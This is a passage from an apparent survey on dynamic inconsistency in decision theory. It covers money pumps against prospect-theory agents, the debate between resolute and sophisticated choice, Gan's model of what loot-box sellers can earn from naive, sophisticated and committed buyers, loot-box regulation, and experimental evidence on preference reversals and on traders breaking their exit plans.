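*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016), a related paper on procrastination, suggests that foresight can leave agents worse off more generally. Its agents multiply immediate costs and rewards by a factor b greater than 1. When they try to collect rewards over a long series of steps, naive agents always get at least 1/b of the best possible total, while sophisticated agents may get only a tiny fraction of it. But when they try to complete a task at the lowest cost, sophisticated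 agents never incur more than b times the minimum, while naive agents' costs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Strack and Ebert's prediction depends on strong assumptions. As Huang and colleagues describe them, the agent must distort small chances of large losses arbitrarily strongly, and it can consider only plans with one upper and one lower limit. Huang and colleagues study rank-dependent agents watching an asset whose price follows a standard share-price model. Depending on the asset and the weighting curve, both naive and sophisticated agents may start and later stop at some threshold. They also find that a naive agent can become sophisticated by repeatedly working out how its later selves would respond to its current plan, and that one round of this reasoning is sometimes enough.

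### Agents that partly understand themselves

Real agents may know that their plans tend to change without knowing by how much. One way to model this is to assume that the agent is mistaken about its own weighting curve. In the $3,000 game, an agent whose γ is 0.61 can be badly wrong about that value and still predict correctly that it will take the $3,000. Its prediction would be wrong only if it believed its γ was above about 0.91.

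But a trader who can choose the prices can exploit any error, however small, by setting a price between what the agent expects to accept and what it will really accept. Suppose the agent believes that its γ is 0.62. It predicts that after passing the first stage it will value an 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,306, but it will actually value it at $2,270. The trader offers to swap the agent's $3,000 ticket for this gamble and to buy the gamble back for $2,300. The agent expects to refuse the $2,300, so it makes the swap. If it passes the first stage, it sells and loses $700, the same as a completely naive agent.

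Kleinberg and colleagues find the same sharp boundary for present bias. Agents that underestimate their bias can do as badly as fully naive ones, while agents that overestimate it lose at most an amount that depends on how strong they believe the bias to be.

Overestimating can also cost a prospect-theory agent money. Suppose it holds the gamble from the start, believes that its γ is 0.60, and hears that a trader will offer $2,250 for the gamble after the first stage. It would refuse this offer but predicts that it would accept, so it will pay up to about $137 to stop the trader from making it.

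An agent might also be unsure whether it will change its mind. In the long-shot pump, it could think that there is some chance it will sell the ticket back for $55.27:

| Chance the agent gives to selling | Highest price for the mixture | Loss when it sells |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60.46 | $5.19 |
| 25% | $58.87 | $3.60 |
| 50% | $56.50 | $1.23 |
| 62% | $55.27 | $0 |

Even an agent that thinks it has a 50% chance of selling will pay too much. The same figures apply if the agent knows it would sell but isn't sure whether the outsider will make an offer.

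An observer can learn something about an agent's self-knowledge by comparing the commitments it buys with what it later does. *Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) develops measures of naivety from this comparison and reports an experiment. A sophisticated person chooses the right commitments, including some that a naive person would overlook. A single commitment is a crude test, though. In the $3,000 game, every agent that believes its γ is below about 0.91 will pay the same $50 to have the $3,000 removed, whether or not it is right about its γ.

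## Commitment and sticking to a plan

A sophisticated agent takes its later choices as given and plans around them. Precommitted and resolute agents instead settle their later choices at the start. A precommitted agent uses an outside device to hold itself to those choices, while a resolute agent does so unaided. A trader who announces every offer in advance cannot pump a precommitted or resolute agent.

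### Ranking whole plans once

In the ticket swap, the outsider charges $40 to replace the agent's $3,000 prize with the gamble on $4,000, and $700 to swap back later. Before the first stage, the agent has three possible plans, which it values as follows with the 1992 estimates:

| Plan | If stage one fails | If stage one passes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket | $0 | $3,000 | 334 |
| Swap and gamble | −$40 | 80% chance of $3,960, otherwise −$40 | 343 |
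| Swap, then swap back | −$40 | $2,260 | 224 |

The naive agent chooses the second plan but ends up following the third. An agent that keeps to the second plan pays the $40, refuses to pay the $700, and gambles. The outsider then loses $10 on average, because it collected $40 for a swap that raised the average amount it pays out from $750 to $800.

The same reasoning covers every pump whose offers the agent knows in advance. Refusing everything is always one of the plans, and it leaves the agent with its starting position. That position dominates any sure loss, and a cumulative agent always ranks a dominated gamble below the one that dominates it. So a plan that ends in a sure loss never comes first. (The agent must use one reference point throughout.)

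Commitment would also help the shopper whose reference point is what they expect. If they leave their wallet at home, they can believe that they will follow their best plan, which was never to buy.

### Risks the agent has already borne

Unlike an agent bound by an outside device, a resolute agent still has a choice to make after passing the first stage, and it seems to choose badly. It turns down $3,000, which it values at 1,148, for a gamble that it values at 898.

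Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that this is the wrong comparison. As Lotito explains the proposal, the agent should apply its original preferences to the whole probability distribution, including the branches that didn't happen. In this game, the agent still counts the 75% chance of nothing after it has avoided that outcome. Gambling is therefore worth 386 to it and taking the $3,000 only 334, the same as at the start, so it still wants to gamble.

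Machina sees the risk of failing as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. Similarly, a lunch someone has already eaten still affects how much they want dinner.

After passing, the naive agent would sell its gamble for $2,300, but Machina's agent wouldn't sell for less than about $3,535, because a 25% chance of that sum is worth as much to it as a 20% chance of $4,000. The gamble pays $3,200 on average, so a trader who bought it for $3,535 would lose money on average.

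Machina's case rests on separability. Under expected utility, each outcome adds its own term to the total, so the agent can delete the branches that didn't happen without changing how it ranks the rest. A prospect-theory agent can't, because the weight it gives an outcome depends on the chances of the others. Gul and Lantto quote Machina's complaint that pump arguments assume "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". The assumption is that an agent whose preferences aren't separable will still choose separably once a risk has resolved.

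### Hammond's demand and McClennen's refusal

Peter Hammond's consequentialism demands exactly what Machina rejects. It requires that the shape of a decision tree make no difference to the consequences the agent ends up with. It also requires the agent to choose at a later node as it would if it met the rest of the tree as a new problem. The $3,000 game allows a comparison of three situations:

| Agent | Signs a binding choice before stage one | Chooses after passing | Faces the same choice with no first stage |
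|---|---|---|---|
| Naive or sophisticated | Gamble | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Resolute | Gamble | Gamble | $3,000 |
| Expected utility, same value function | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

Whether the agent signs before the first stage or chooses after it, the same two prospects are available, a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. Hammond therefore requires the same choice in both situations. Because history shouldn't affect what the agent chooses, the choice after passing the first stage must also match the choice with no first stage. Together, these requirements amount to the independence axiom, so only the last agent in the table meets them.

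*Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, breaks Hammond's principle into separate conditions, so that someone can reject one and keep the others. McClennen rejects separability. His resolute agent makes the same choice before and after the first stage, and accepts that it would choose differently if there were no first stage. Lotito considers this substantially equivalent to Machina's approach. The two agents behave alike, but Machina's gambles after passing the first stage because it still wants to, while McClennen's gambles because it resolved to, although it would take the $3,000 if the choice were new.

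*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates the case in terms of regret, starting with an example from Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, which looks small next to the price of the car. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such predictable regrets in every finite decision tree only if its preferences satisfy independence.

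But in the proof, whether a consequence is regrettable depends on what the agent would choose if it had only a given pair of options. Gambling after the first stage is regrettable by that test, because the agent would take the $3,000 if its only options were the $3,000 and the gamble. Machina's agent can answer that its choice was different because it had already borne a 75% risk of getting nothing. Someone who rejects separability therefore has no reason to accept the test.

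### Why a past risk should matter now

Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it but prefers tossing a coin to choosing. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother gives her the treat without wanting another toss. The first toss seems to affect what she prefers, and reasonably so. Gustafsson replies that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly, so the mother's preferences about outcomes already explain her choice. Gul and Lantto suspect that the example depends on fairness and on a prize that can't be divided, neither of which has much to do with gambling for money.

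Under a weaker condition than Hammond's, a past risk may affect a choice if it has changed what the agent can get, because the agent might then be disappointed or elated. The risk should make no difference if the agent's favourite option is still available and everything else available now was available at the start.

The pessimist with w(p) = p², which values a ticket with a 50% chance of $1,000 at $250, violates even this condition. Suppose it can take the ticket at once or enter a draw that gives it $250 in cash 30% of the time and otherwise lets it choose between the cash and the ticket. If it enters and gets the choice, neither option should disappoint it, since it could have secured either from the start. But if it counts the past draw as Machina proposes, it values the whole gamble, including the draw, at only $197.50 if it takes the ticket. It would therefore pay almost $58 to get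 the cash instead of the ticket, even though it values the two equally on their own.

This behaviour is strange, but the pessimist isn't being exploited, because it would have approved the payment before the draw and still ends up with something it ranks above the mixture. People didn't behave this way in the experiment by Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, which counts against Machina's rule as a description of people, though not as advice.

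### Keeping a plan when it costs something

The choice McClennen's agent makes is harder to justify, because the agent prefers the $3,000 when it turns the money down. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

In the simplest version, the agent acts against its preference. Gustafsson calls this irrational if the preference already accounts for everything the agent cares about. The agent could reply that it did better by adopting the plan than by never adopting it. But that comparison no longer applies after the first stage, when the alternative to gambling is $3,000 in hand.

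Perhaps adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences. The agent would then escape the pump, but Gustafsson would still count the money-pump argument as successful, because the agent had to give up its original preferences to escape. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes the agent unable to deviate. Gustafsson doubts that plans can do this. If they could, adopting one would be an extra option missing from the original tree, like Ulysses's rope, and one could design a tree in which that option costs too much to be worth taking. A milder kind of resolve, where the agent keeps to a plan only when it doesn't prefer to deviate, wouldn't help an agent that clearly prefers the $3,000.

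In the other two versions, the agent wants to be steadfast. Gustafsson argues that a second-order desire to be steadfast belongs among the agent's overall preferences. The description of each outcome would then have to include whether the agent kept to its plan. Gustafsson puts Machina's proposal in this group and objects that it is irrational to care about an old plan for its own sake, because whatever the agent gave up earlier is a sunk cost.

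Gustafsson acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may rationally care about and so goes beyond a purely formal theory. That is a substantial addition to an argument about the structure of preferences. It also fits Machina's agent poorly, since that agent places no value on keeping plans. The agent applies the same weights to the same whole distribution before and after the first stage, and would gamble even if it had never made a plan. The lunch analogy is more vulnerable, because lunch leaves a person full, whereas surviving a 75% risk of getting nothing changes nothing except that the agent can still win something.

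A more practical doubt is whether anyone can be resolute. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), another chapter of McClennen's book, considers the objection that agents can make resolutions but can't carry them out. If so, an agent that tries to be resolute will behave like a naive one. It would then be unfair to criticise the sophisticated agent for paying an outsider to hold it to its plan, since it could never have done that itself.

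George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, describes one way resolve could work. A person who sees today's choice as a sign of their future choices has more to lose by giving in. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one's own later motives. In the $3,000 game, taking the money gains the agent about 250 units of value. If it believes that giving in once means giving in every time, it loses about 52 units on each future game. Five future games would be enough to keep it resolute, provided it values each game separately. Ainslie's mechanism avoids Gustafsson's first objection because it gives the agent a present reason to gamble, but not if the agent will play only once.

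Resolve also makes planning harder. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats resolve as cooperation between an agent's successive selves. It points out that an agent without separability can't use dynamic programming, which relies on backward induction. Such an agent has to compare whole plans instead. With 20 separate yes-or-no decisions, a sophisticated agent makes 20 comparisons, while a resolute one may have to rank over a million plans.

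### Unforeseen offers and the start of the plan

An agent can't include an offer in its plan if it doesn't know the offer is coming. Suppose the trader mentions the $2,300 only after the first stage. McClennen's agent has a plan to gamble but no decision about this offer, so it needs a general rule for surprises. Machina's agent already has such a rule. It compares a 25% chance of $2,300 with a 20% chance of $4,000 and refuses the offer.

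That rule depends on knowing what would have happened in the other branches. Take an agent that has $100, values money linearly and counts every outcome as a gain, with γ = 0.61. After a coin lands heads, a trader unexpectedly offers the agent a 2% chance of $1,000 for $85. The agent assumes that on tails it would have kept its $100, so it sees the offer as adding a 1% chance overall. It would pay up to about $88 for that, so it buys. But the trader would have made the same offer on tails, so the agent has bought a 2% chance overall, which is worth only about $81 to it. It ends up with a prospect it ranks below its original $100, though only because it was wrong about the trader.

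It is also unclear when the first plan begins. If McClennen's agent first hears of the game after passing the first stage, it has made no resolution. McClennen allows such an agent to ask what it would have resolved if it had considered the matter earlier, but the answer depends on how much earlier. It would gamble if it had started before the first stage, and take the $3,000 if it had started after. Machina's agent has a similar problem, because everyone's present wealth is the result of countless risks they have already survived. The agent can't count all of them, and to count only those in the current deal, it needs some way to decide where the deal began.

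Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, questions the decision trees used in the standard argument. An investor knows that a new drug has a one-third chance of performing at a regular level, but she doesn't know how the remaining two-thirds is split between good and bad. She would rather bet on "regular" than on "good", because she knows the odds. For the same reason, she would rather bet on "good or bad" than on "regular or bad". If she later learns only that the performance isn't bad, both choices become a choice between regular and good. According to the standard argument, she must then contradict one of her earlier preferences.

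Hill replies that the argument assumes she expected to learn exactly this and nothing else. She might have thought the company would publish a partial report, or none. Her first choice then covers several possible situations, and she can want different bets in them without being inconsistent. Hill shows that if she did expect only that news, dynamic consistency restricts her starting beliefs to a form that wouldn't produce her original pair of preferences.

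This is a good reply to a theorist who draws a tree without asking what the agent expects. It does little to help a prospect-theory agent facing Green's outsider, who can announce every stage and its odds. Hill's proofs also concern unknown probabilities, not known probabilities that the agent weights unevenly. The closest equivalent in the $3,000 game is the agent that gives up reduction, because that agent no longer has the preference a pump would exploit.

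### What a committed agent still buys

A committed agent buys a single skewed gamble at the same price as a naive one, and for the same average loss.

Commitment can even increase the average loss. In the long-shot pump, the naive agent pays $60.46 for a mixture, sells any ticket it gets, and always ends up $5.19 poorer. A committed agent pays the same price but keeps any ticket it gets, as it planned. This gives it a 0.7% chance of $1,000 and a 30% chance of $55.27, which together pay $23.58 on average. It avoids the sure loss of $5.19 but loses $36.88 on average, about seven times as much.

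Commitment can also make an agent more willing to start gambling. In the casino, a sophisticated agent with no commitment device stays out because it can't trust itself to follow a good plan. If it can bind itself to stop after losing $1 or winning $99, it goes in. If each $1 bet wins with a probability of 49.9%, this plan has a prospect-theory value of about 0.67 but loses the agent about 19 cents on average. That is far better than the naive agent's ruin, but worse than staying out, where the agent would lose nothing.

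### Who controls the device

An outside commitment device doesn't bind the agent if the people who can undo it are willing to. Suppose the agent signs a contract with the house that obliges it to gamble. After passing the first stage, it would pay up to $730 to be released. The house also wants to release it, because the gamble costs the house $3,200 on average and the sure prize costs $3,000. So the house could charge $45 for the contract and another $700 to cancel it. Compared with keeping its original 25% chance of $3,000, the agent would be $45 poorer if it failed the first stage and $745 poorer if it passed. A sophisticated agent that foresaw the cancellation wouldn't pay the $45, so the scheme works only on an agent that thinks the contract is final.

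| Device | Who can undo it | What an exploiter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the house | Agent and house together | Sell the contract, then sell a release |
| Contract with a third party | Agent and third party together | Pay the third party to release the agent |
| Spending cap run by the casino | Agent, on the casino's terms | Make the cap easy to raise |
| Spending cap run by a bank | Agent, on the bank's terms | Lend the agent money |
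| Stop order with a broker | Agent, until the sale | Encourage the agent to cancel |
| Resolve | Agent | Nothing to sell or cancel |

A spending cap limits how much the agent can lose, whatever new plan it makes. But a cap that the agent can raise won't stop the naive gambler, who prefers to play on at every level of wealth. Even a waiting period might not help. At $99, the agent wants to continue because it is $1 below its reference point of $100. By the next day, it may regard $99 as its new reference point, and then the plan to stop after losing $1 or winning $99 attracts it again.

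A stop order tells a broker to sell an investment automatically if its price falls to a set limit. The order saves the agent from deciding at that moment, but the agent can usually cancel it beforehand. Ebert and Strack's naive investor would cancel it, because when the price is just above the limit, the investor already prefers a new plan with a lower limit. It might still place the order if doing so was free, since it expects to sell at that price anyway. But it wouldn't pay anything to make the order irrevocable, because it sees no risk that it will want to cancel.

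## What a loot-box seller can earn from each type of buyer

So far, the naive, sophisticated and committed agents have mostly faced different traders, which makes their losses hard to compare. *Gacha Game* (Gan, 2023) models all three facing the same seller, who has a single item to sell and knows exactly how the buyer weights probabilities.

The item is a video game prize that players get from loot boxes, which are paid packs with random contents. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, compares them to packs of baseball cards, which all cost the same although very few contain a valuable card. Games that make most of their money this way are called gacha games. One of them, Genshin Impact, took in $3 billion in its first year.

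### One item and one-way payments

The buyer values the item at θ and makes a total payment T, which may be random. They value the whole deal at

θ × w₊(chance of getting the item) − λ × ∫₀^∞ w₋(P(T > y)) dy

The integral sums the payment dollar by dollar, weighting each dollar by the chance that the buyer has to pay it. This applies the cumulative weighting of the 1992 model to a payment. The buyer values money linearly and counts the item as a gain and the payment as a separate loss.

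At a fixed price, a buyer who values the item at θ and has a loss-aversion coefficient of λ pays at most θ/λ. For example, a buyer with λ = 2.25 who values the item at $225 pays at most $100. Loss aversion lowers the revenue from every scheme in the same proportion, so it does not affect which scheme is best. The amounts below are scaled so that the highest fixed price the buyer will pay is $100, and they use the 1992 weighting curve with γ = 0.65.

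The seller can't earn more than the fixed price of $100 from an expected utility maximiser who values money linearly, so any revenue above that comes from probability weighting. The seller already knows what the item is worth to the buyer, so it has no reason to use random prices to separate keen buyers from reluctant ones.

Gan also assumes that the seller can charge the buyer but never pay them. Many countries forbid game companies from paying players, usually because that would amount to gambling. If the seller could pay out money, it could sell long shots like Azevedo and Gottlieb's, and its profit would have no upper limit.

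### A random bill for the committed buyer

A committed buyer accepts or refuses the whole deal once, at the start. The seller's best scheme always delivers the item and randomises only the price. A dollar that the buyer has to pay with probability p earns the seller p dollars on average, but it feels to the buyer like w₋(p) dollars. The seller therefore looks for the probability that the buyer underweights most, and its revenue rises by the factor

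μ* = max p / w₋(p)

With γ = 0.65, the best p is about 77%. The buyer weights this chance at only 0.615, so μ* is about 1.25. The seller gives the item away 23% of the time and charges $163 otherwise. To the buyer this seems no worse than paying $100 for certain, but they pay $125 on average.

The scheme fails without commitment, because the buyer backs out once they learn that they owe $163 for something they would buy for at most $100.

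### Boxes and a guaranteed purchase for the sophisticated buyer

A sophisticated buyer knows they can leave at any moment, so at every step the seller has to make continuing at least as attractive as leaving, however much the buyer has already spent.

In a scheme with one box, the seller charges $32.27 for a 16% chance of the item. If the box fails, the buyer can have the item for $100, which they are willing to pay because it is exactly their limit. Before buying the box, they therefore face a certain payment of $32.27 and an 84% chance of paying another $100. They give that chance a weight of 0.677, so the deal seems to cost $32.27 + $67.73 = $100, and they accept. The seller earns $32.27 + 0.84 × $100 = $116.27 on average.

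The seller earns more by offering more boxes. With two boxes that each have a 10% chance of winning, at prices of $16.14 and $25.45, followed by the same offer at $100, the seller earns about $120. Gan proves that the best scheme continues this pattern, with a long series of small boxes and then a guaranteed purchase at full price. Under this scheme, the buyer is indifferent between continuing and quitting at every step, and the seller earns $124 on average.

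Real games use a slightly different scheme called "hard pity." The box stays the same for a fixed number of purchases, and a player who still hasn't won then gets the item free. With well-chosen odds and prices, this scheme earns the seller $121. Like the best scheme, it gives the buyer a large chance of paying close to the maximum, and the buyer underweights large probabilities.

The seller earns only $84 from boxes that never change and carry no guarantee, which is less than they would earn by charging a fixed price. These boxes carry a small chance of an enormous total bill, and a buyer who foresees buying more of them overweights that chance.

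These figures depend on how strongly the buyer distorts probabilities. In Gan's calculations, the best scheme earns $158 with γ = 0.50 and $113 with γ = 0.75. The figures depend less on the choice of theory, since the schemes for committed and sophisticated buyers stay optimal under rank-dependent utility. These schemes also stay optimal if the buyer puts the item and the payment in one account, but the proof requires λ to be 1 and the weighting curve to be symmetric, and Gan concedes that neither assumption is realistic.

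### The same box for ever for the naive buyer

The seller earns the most from a naive buyer by offering the same box in every period, with probability x of delivering the item. The buyer plans to try once more and then quit, so they ignore how much they are spending in total. If the box fails, they make the same plan again.

Suppose each box has a 1.5% chance of containing the item. The buyer gives this chance a weight of 0.060 and will pay $6 for the box, although 1.5% of $100 is only $1.50. They need about 67 boxes on average, so they spend $400 on average. A sophisticated buyer with no other way to get the item would pay only about $1.26 per box.

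If later payments are worth less to the seller, it prefers not to wait too long for them. Let δ be the value today of a dollar received one period later. The seller is still selling boxes after k failures with probability (1 − x)^k, and a payment at that point is worth δ^k of its face value. Adding up all these terms gives 1/(1 − (1 − x)δ), so naivety multiplies the seller's revenue by

max w₊(x) / (1 − (1 − x)δ)

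With δ = 0.99 and x = 0.015, the numerator is 0.0600 and the denominator is 0.02485, so the ratio is 2.42. No other x does noticeably better.

The seller can also apply the random pricing it uses on the committed buyer to each box. Instead of charging $6, it charges $9.76 with a probability of 77% and nothing otherwise. This raises the average price per box by the factor μ*, about 1.25, so the total factor is 1.25 × 2.42, or about 3.0. The seller earns a discounted $303, and the buyer pays about $500 on average for an item they would have refused at $101.

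The factor is sensitive to δ, rising to about 5.7 at δ = 0.999, where the best box has a chance of only about 0.18%. Without discounting, the factor is w₊(x)/x, the degree to which the buyer overweights the chance. It is 25 for a chance of 1 in 10,000 and 126 for 1 in a million. Since the curve is infinitely steep at zero, the seller can raise its profit without limit by making the chance smaller and waiting longer. This would require a buyer who is immortal, extremely rich and sensitive to even the tiniest chances.

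Players open boxes seconds apart, so interest rates hardly matter. But δ can also stand for the chance that a player who has just failed will buy again. If δ is 0.99, one player in a hundred gives up after each failure, and the seller still earns three times the fixed price.

### What foresight and commitment are worth

| Buyer | Scheme | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Fixed price | $100 |
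| Sophisticated | Unchanging boxes | $84 |
| Sophisticated | Hard pity | $121 |
| Sophisticated | Boxes, then full price (optimal) | $124 |
| Committed | Free or $163 at random (optimal) | $125 |
| Naive | Unchanging boxes with random prices, δ = 0.99 (optimal) | $303 |

Foresight reduces what the seller can earn above the fixed price by nearly nine-tenths. Commitment raises the average price the buyer pays by less than $2, because the seller no longer has to keep the buyer willing at every step. The committed buyer is no worse off by their own standards, since they value both optimal schemes at zero when they start.

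The timing assumptions differ in the last row. In the sophisticated buyer's model, every payment is known in advance and the buyer can leave before making it. In the naive buyer's model, the price of a box can be random and the buyer must pay whatever comes up. A sophisticated buyer facing that kind of box would pay $125, the same as a committed buyer, while the naive buyer pays $303. The whole difference comes from the naive buyer's false belief that each box is the last. Even without random prices, the seller can earn $242 after discounting by selling the naive buyer plain boxes at $6.

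### Genshin Impact's odds

Early gacha games sold unchanging boxes. In 2016 Granblue Fantasy introduced a guarantee after 300 purchases, and most later games adopted similar ones. Gan notes that the industry moved from the most profitable scheme for selling to naive buyers to one close to the most profitable for selling to sophisticated buyers.

Genshin Impact appears to fit the model especially well. Gan describes a box with a 0.6% chance of the prize on each purchase and a guarantee at the 90th, which 58% of buyers would reach. With γ = 0.65, this is almost exactly the best hard pity scheme for the seller.

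In the actual game, though, the odds must rise before the 90th box. According to the Genshin Impact Wiki, the chance of a top-rated (five-star) character is 0.6% per box, but the average rate including the guarantee is 1.6%, or one in every 62.5 boxes. If the odds stayed at 0.6% until the 90th box, players would need 69.7 boxes on average, a rate of only 1.43%. Tests by players suggest that the odds start to rise at about the 74th box. About 64% of players get that far without a prize, and they must need only about five more boxes on average to produce the published rate, so far fewer than 58% can reach the 90th.

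This correction makes little difference to the seller's revenue, because many schemes earn nearly as much as the best one. With the rising odds, the scheme still earns about $121 on the $100 scale. A hard pity scheme earns at least $118 whether 50% or 80% of buyers reach the guarantee, so a game could fall in this range without anyone tuning it to probability weighting.

Players usually want one featured character, which makes the fit worse. When they win a five-star character, it is the featured one only about half the time. If it isn't, the next one is guaranteed to be, so the maximum is 180 boxes. GamesRadar's *$475 for one character in a video game* reports the figures the game now publishes, a 1.103% overall chance per box and a cost of $1.98 to $475.20. A player therefore needs about 91 boxes on average, for roughly $180 to $240. Under Gan's model, this double gamble would earn only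 about $111 on the $100 scale. A company maximising profit from sophisticated buyers of a single character would drop the second gamble.

The move to guarantees also has other possible explanations. A 2016 Chinese rule required companies to cap the number of boxes players might need and to tell them the cap. Gan, who spoke to people in the industry, says that players tend to see any change in pricing as an attempt to exploit them, while a free item looks generous.

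A guarantee also doesn't show that players have foresight, because it limits the cost of only one character and the game keeps releasing new ones. A player who always believes the current character will be their last can keep spending for as long as the game runs. GamesRadar mentions one account on which more than $200,000 had been spent.

Some players may also have misunderstood the odds, unlike Gan's buyers. Ferguson, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, describes an advertisement for a featured character whose first page of details showed 50%. The chance per box was 0.3%, which players could work out only by clicking again and reading further. A player who believed the first figure would have bought boxes without overweighting any probabilities.

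### Rules on loot boxes in 2026

Gan's model supports three kinds of rule, the first of which is a ban on resale. If players can sell their prizes for money, the seller is in effect paying out cash, and it could even secretly buy prizes back to keep their price high. The limits on its profit then disappear. Dutch regulators drew a similar line in 2018, when they found that four of the ten games they examined broke gambling law because players could trade the prizes outside the game. A game can block transfers between accounts, but it is hard to stop people from reselling physical toys bought in sealed "blind boxes".

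Guaranteeing the item within a fixed number of boxes protects naive buyers. If the seller of the $6 boxes had to hand over the item by the 90th box, and kept its prices and odds the same, the average bill would fall from $400 to about $297, and nobody would pay more than $540. Gan argues that such a limit could be justified even if regulators accept probability weighting as a genuine preference, because naive buyers also mispredict their own behavior. A cap on total spending would work the same way. China's 2016 rule capped only the number of boxes a player could buy in a day, so a naive buyer could return the next day, again planning to buy just one more.

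Recent measures in the US and Europe mostly concern children and disclosure. In January 2025, the FTC announced a $20 million settlement with Genshin Impact's maker. The order requires the company to publish its odds, let players buy boxes directly with real money, and get a parent's consent before selling them to anyone under 16. It doesn't cap spending or require a guarantee.

The UK doesn't treat loot boxes as gambling under its 2005 Gambling Act. On 4 December 2026, DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) announced a plan for the industry that covers age checks, awareness of risks, clearer information, and monitoring. In the department's research, 45% of the children surveyed had spent money on loot boxes. The announcement mentions spending limits only among the existing tools for parents. Tupikova's *UK Loot Box Plan* (2026) reports that the plan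 is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress is slow.

The European Commission went further on 11 November 2026 by proposing the Digital Fairness Act. According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), sellers couldn't sell loot boxes to players they know are under 18, or to anyone in games aimed at minors. Adults could still buy them in other games, but sellers would have to show the odds and offer a simple way to switch loot boxes off. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

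Showing the odds would help players who misread them, but Gan's naive buyer already knows the odds. The off switch is a commitment device that a sophisticated buyer might use if the boxes are badly designed, but a naive buyer who plans to buy only one more box has no reason to use it.

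## Evidence from people, markets and language models

Gan's figures come from a model of a seller and a buyer. Economists have studied real people by trading against their inconsistent answers and by comparing what gamblers and investors planned with what they later did.

### Trading against preference reversals

The experiments closest to a money pump exploit an inconsistency called preference reversal. An experimenter shows someone two bets, one with a large chance of a modest prize (the P bet) and one with a small chance of a large prize (the $ bet). Many people choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

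Suppose someone prices the $ bet at $6 and the P bet at $4, but prefers the P bet when choosing between the two. A trader can sell them the $ bet for $6, let them swap it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for $4. The person then owns the same things as before but has $2 less.

A prospect-theory agent with a fixed reference point wouldn't lose money this way, because it gives each bet a single value and uses that value both to choose and to set prices. So the people in these experiments have a different fault from the naive agent in the ticket swap, but their behaviour still shows how people react when a cycle of trades costs them money.

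Economists have studied arbitrage against preference reversals since at least 1985, when Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien published *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put participants who gave inconsistent answers through a cycle of losing trades. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that these participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and applied the lesson to new bets. Since the experimenters imposed the trades, the results don't show how many people would have accepted them freely.

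Loomes and colleagues also describe later experiments by Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and others, in which the lesson carried over even to hypothetical questions where the prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. The lesson also had an effect when the experimenters only described a money pump and nobody lost money. People mainly responded by putting lower prices on $ bets, and they then also valued other low-probability lotteries less. This matters for sellers of skewed gambles, who depend on buyers overvaluing small chances. It is unclear, though, whether these people had become more consistent or just warier of long shots.

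Some preference reversals may be little more than random error. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined earlier data and found that when people had a financial reason to state their true prices, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted as well as any model could. A trader can't rely on such errors, because the next one may go the other way. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, Kim and Hoffman (2015) removed reversals by letting people watch the lotteries being played before they decided.

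People seem to learn less from ordinary trading than from a money pump. Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited inconsistent participants. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not fade.

They suggest that markets correct only the mistakes that cost people money. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, suppose someone bids $14 for an item worth at most $10 to them. If the next bid is $12, they overpay and learn to bid less. If the next bid is $9, they get a bargain, and if somebody else bids $15, they buy nothing. Neither of those outcomes gives them a reason to change their bid.

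By the same reasoning, a buyer who pays $26 for a 1% chance of a large prize may never learn to pay less. They know the ticket will probably lose, so a loss gives them no new reason to think it was overpriced.

Loomes and colleagues think that outside the laboratory, obvious money pumps are mostly confidence tricks. People avoid them by following simple rules that work whatever their preferences are, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep.

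### Planning to stop and carrying on

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) test the naive agent's mistake more directly. They studied 187,521 traders at an online brokerage, who opened about 15.6 million positions between 2013 and 2015. Most positions were bets on exchange rates, and a typical one lasted less than four hours.

The brokerage made every trader set two limits when opening a position, one for gains and one for losses. If the price reached either limit, the position closed automatically. Until then, the trader could move the limits or close the position by hand.

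Among the traders, 46% most often planned to exit at a smaller loss than gain, 32% most often planned the opposite, and 22% most often set equal limits, which was the brokerage's default. The plan that Barberis's casino model predicts was therefore the most popular, but fewer than half of the traders favored it.

The traders' later behavior fits the model better. They most often responded to a loss by moving the loss limit further away, and to a gain by selling before reaching the gain limit. Counting the effect of borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit. When it closed, the loss limit was 5.5 points larger than the gain limit. Heimer and colleagues' simulations of the original plans produced many small losses and a few large gains, but the traders ended up with many small gains and a few large losses.

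A trader might have a good reason to move a limit, such as news about the currency, although the short holding times make this unlikely. Active traders in this market lose money on average, but they might also have lost money if they had stuck to their plans. The records therefore show many broken plans, but not how much money traders lost by breaking them.

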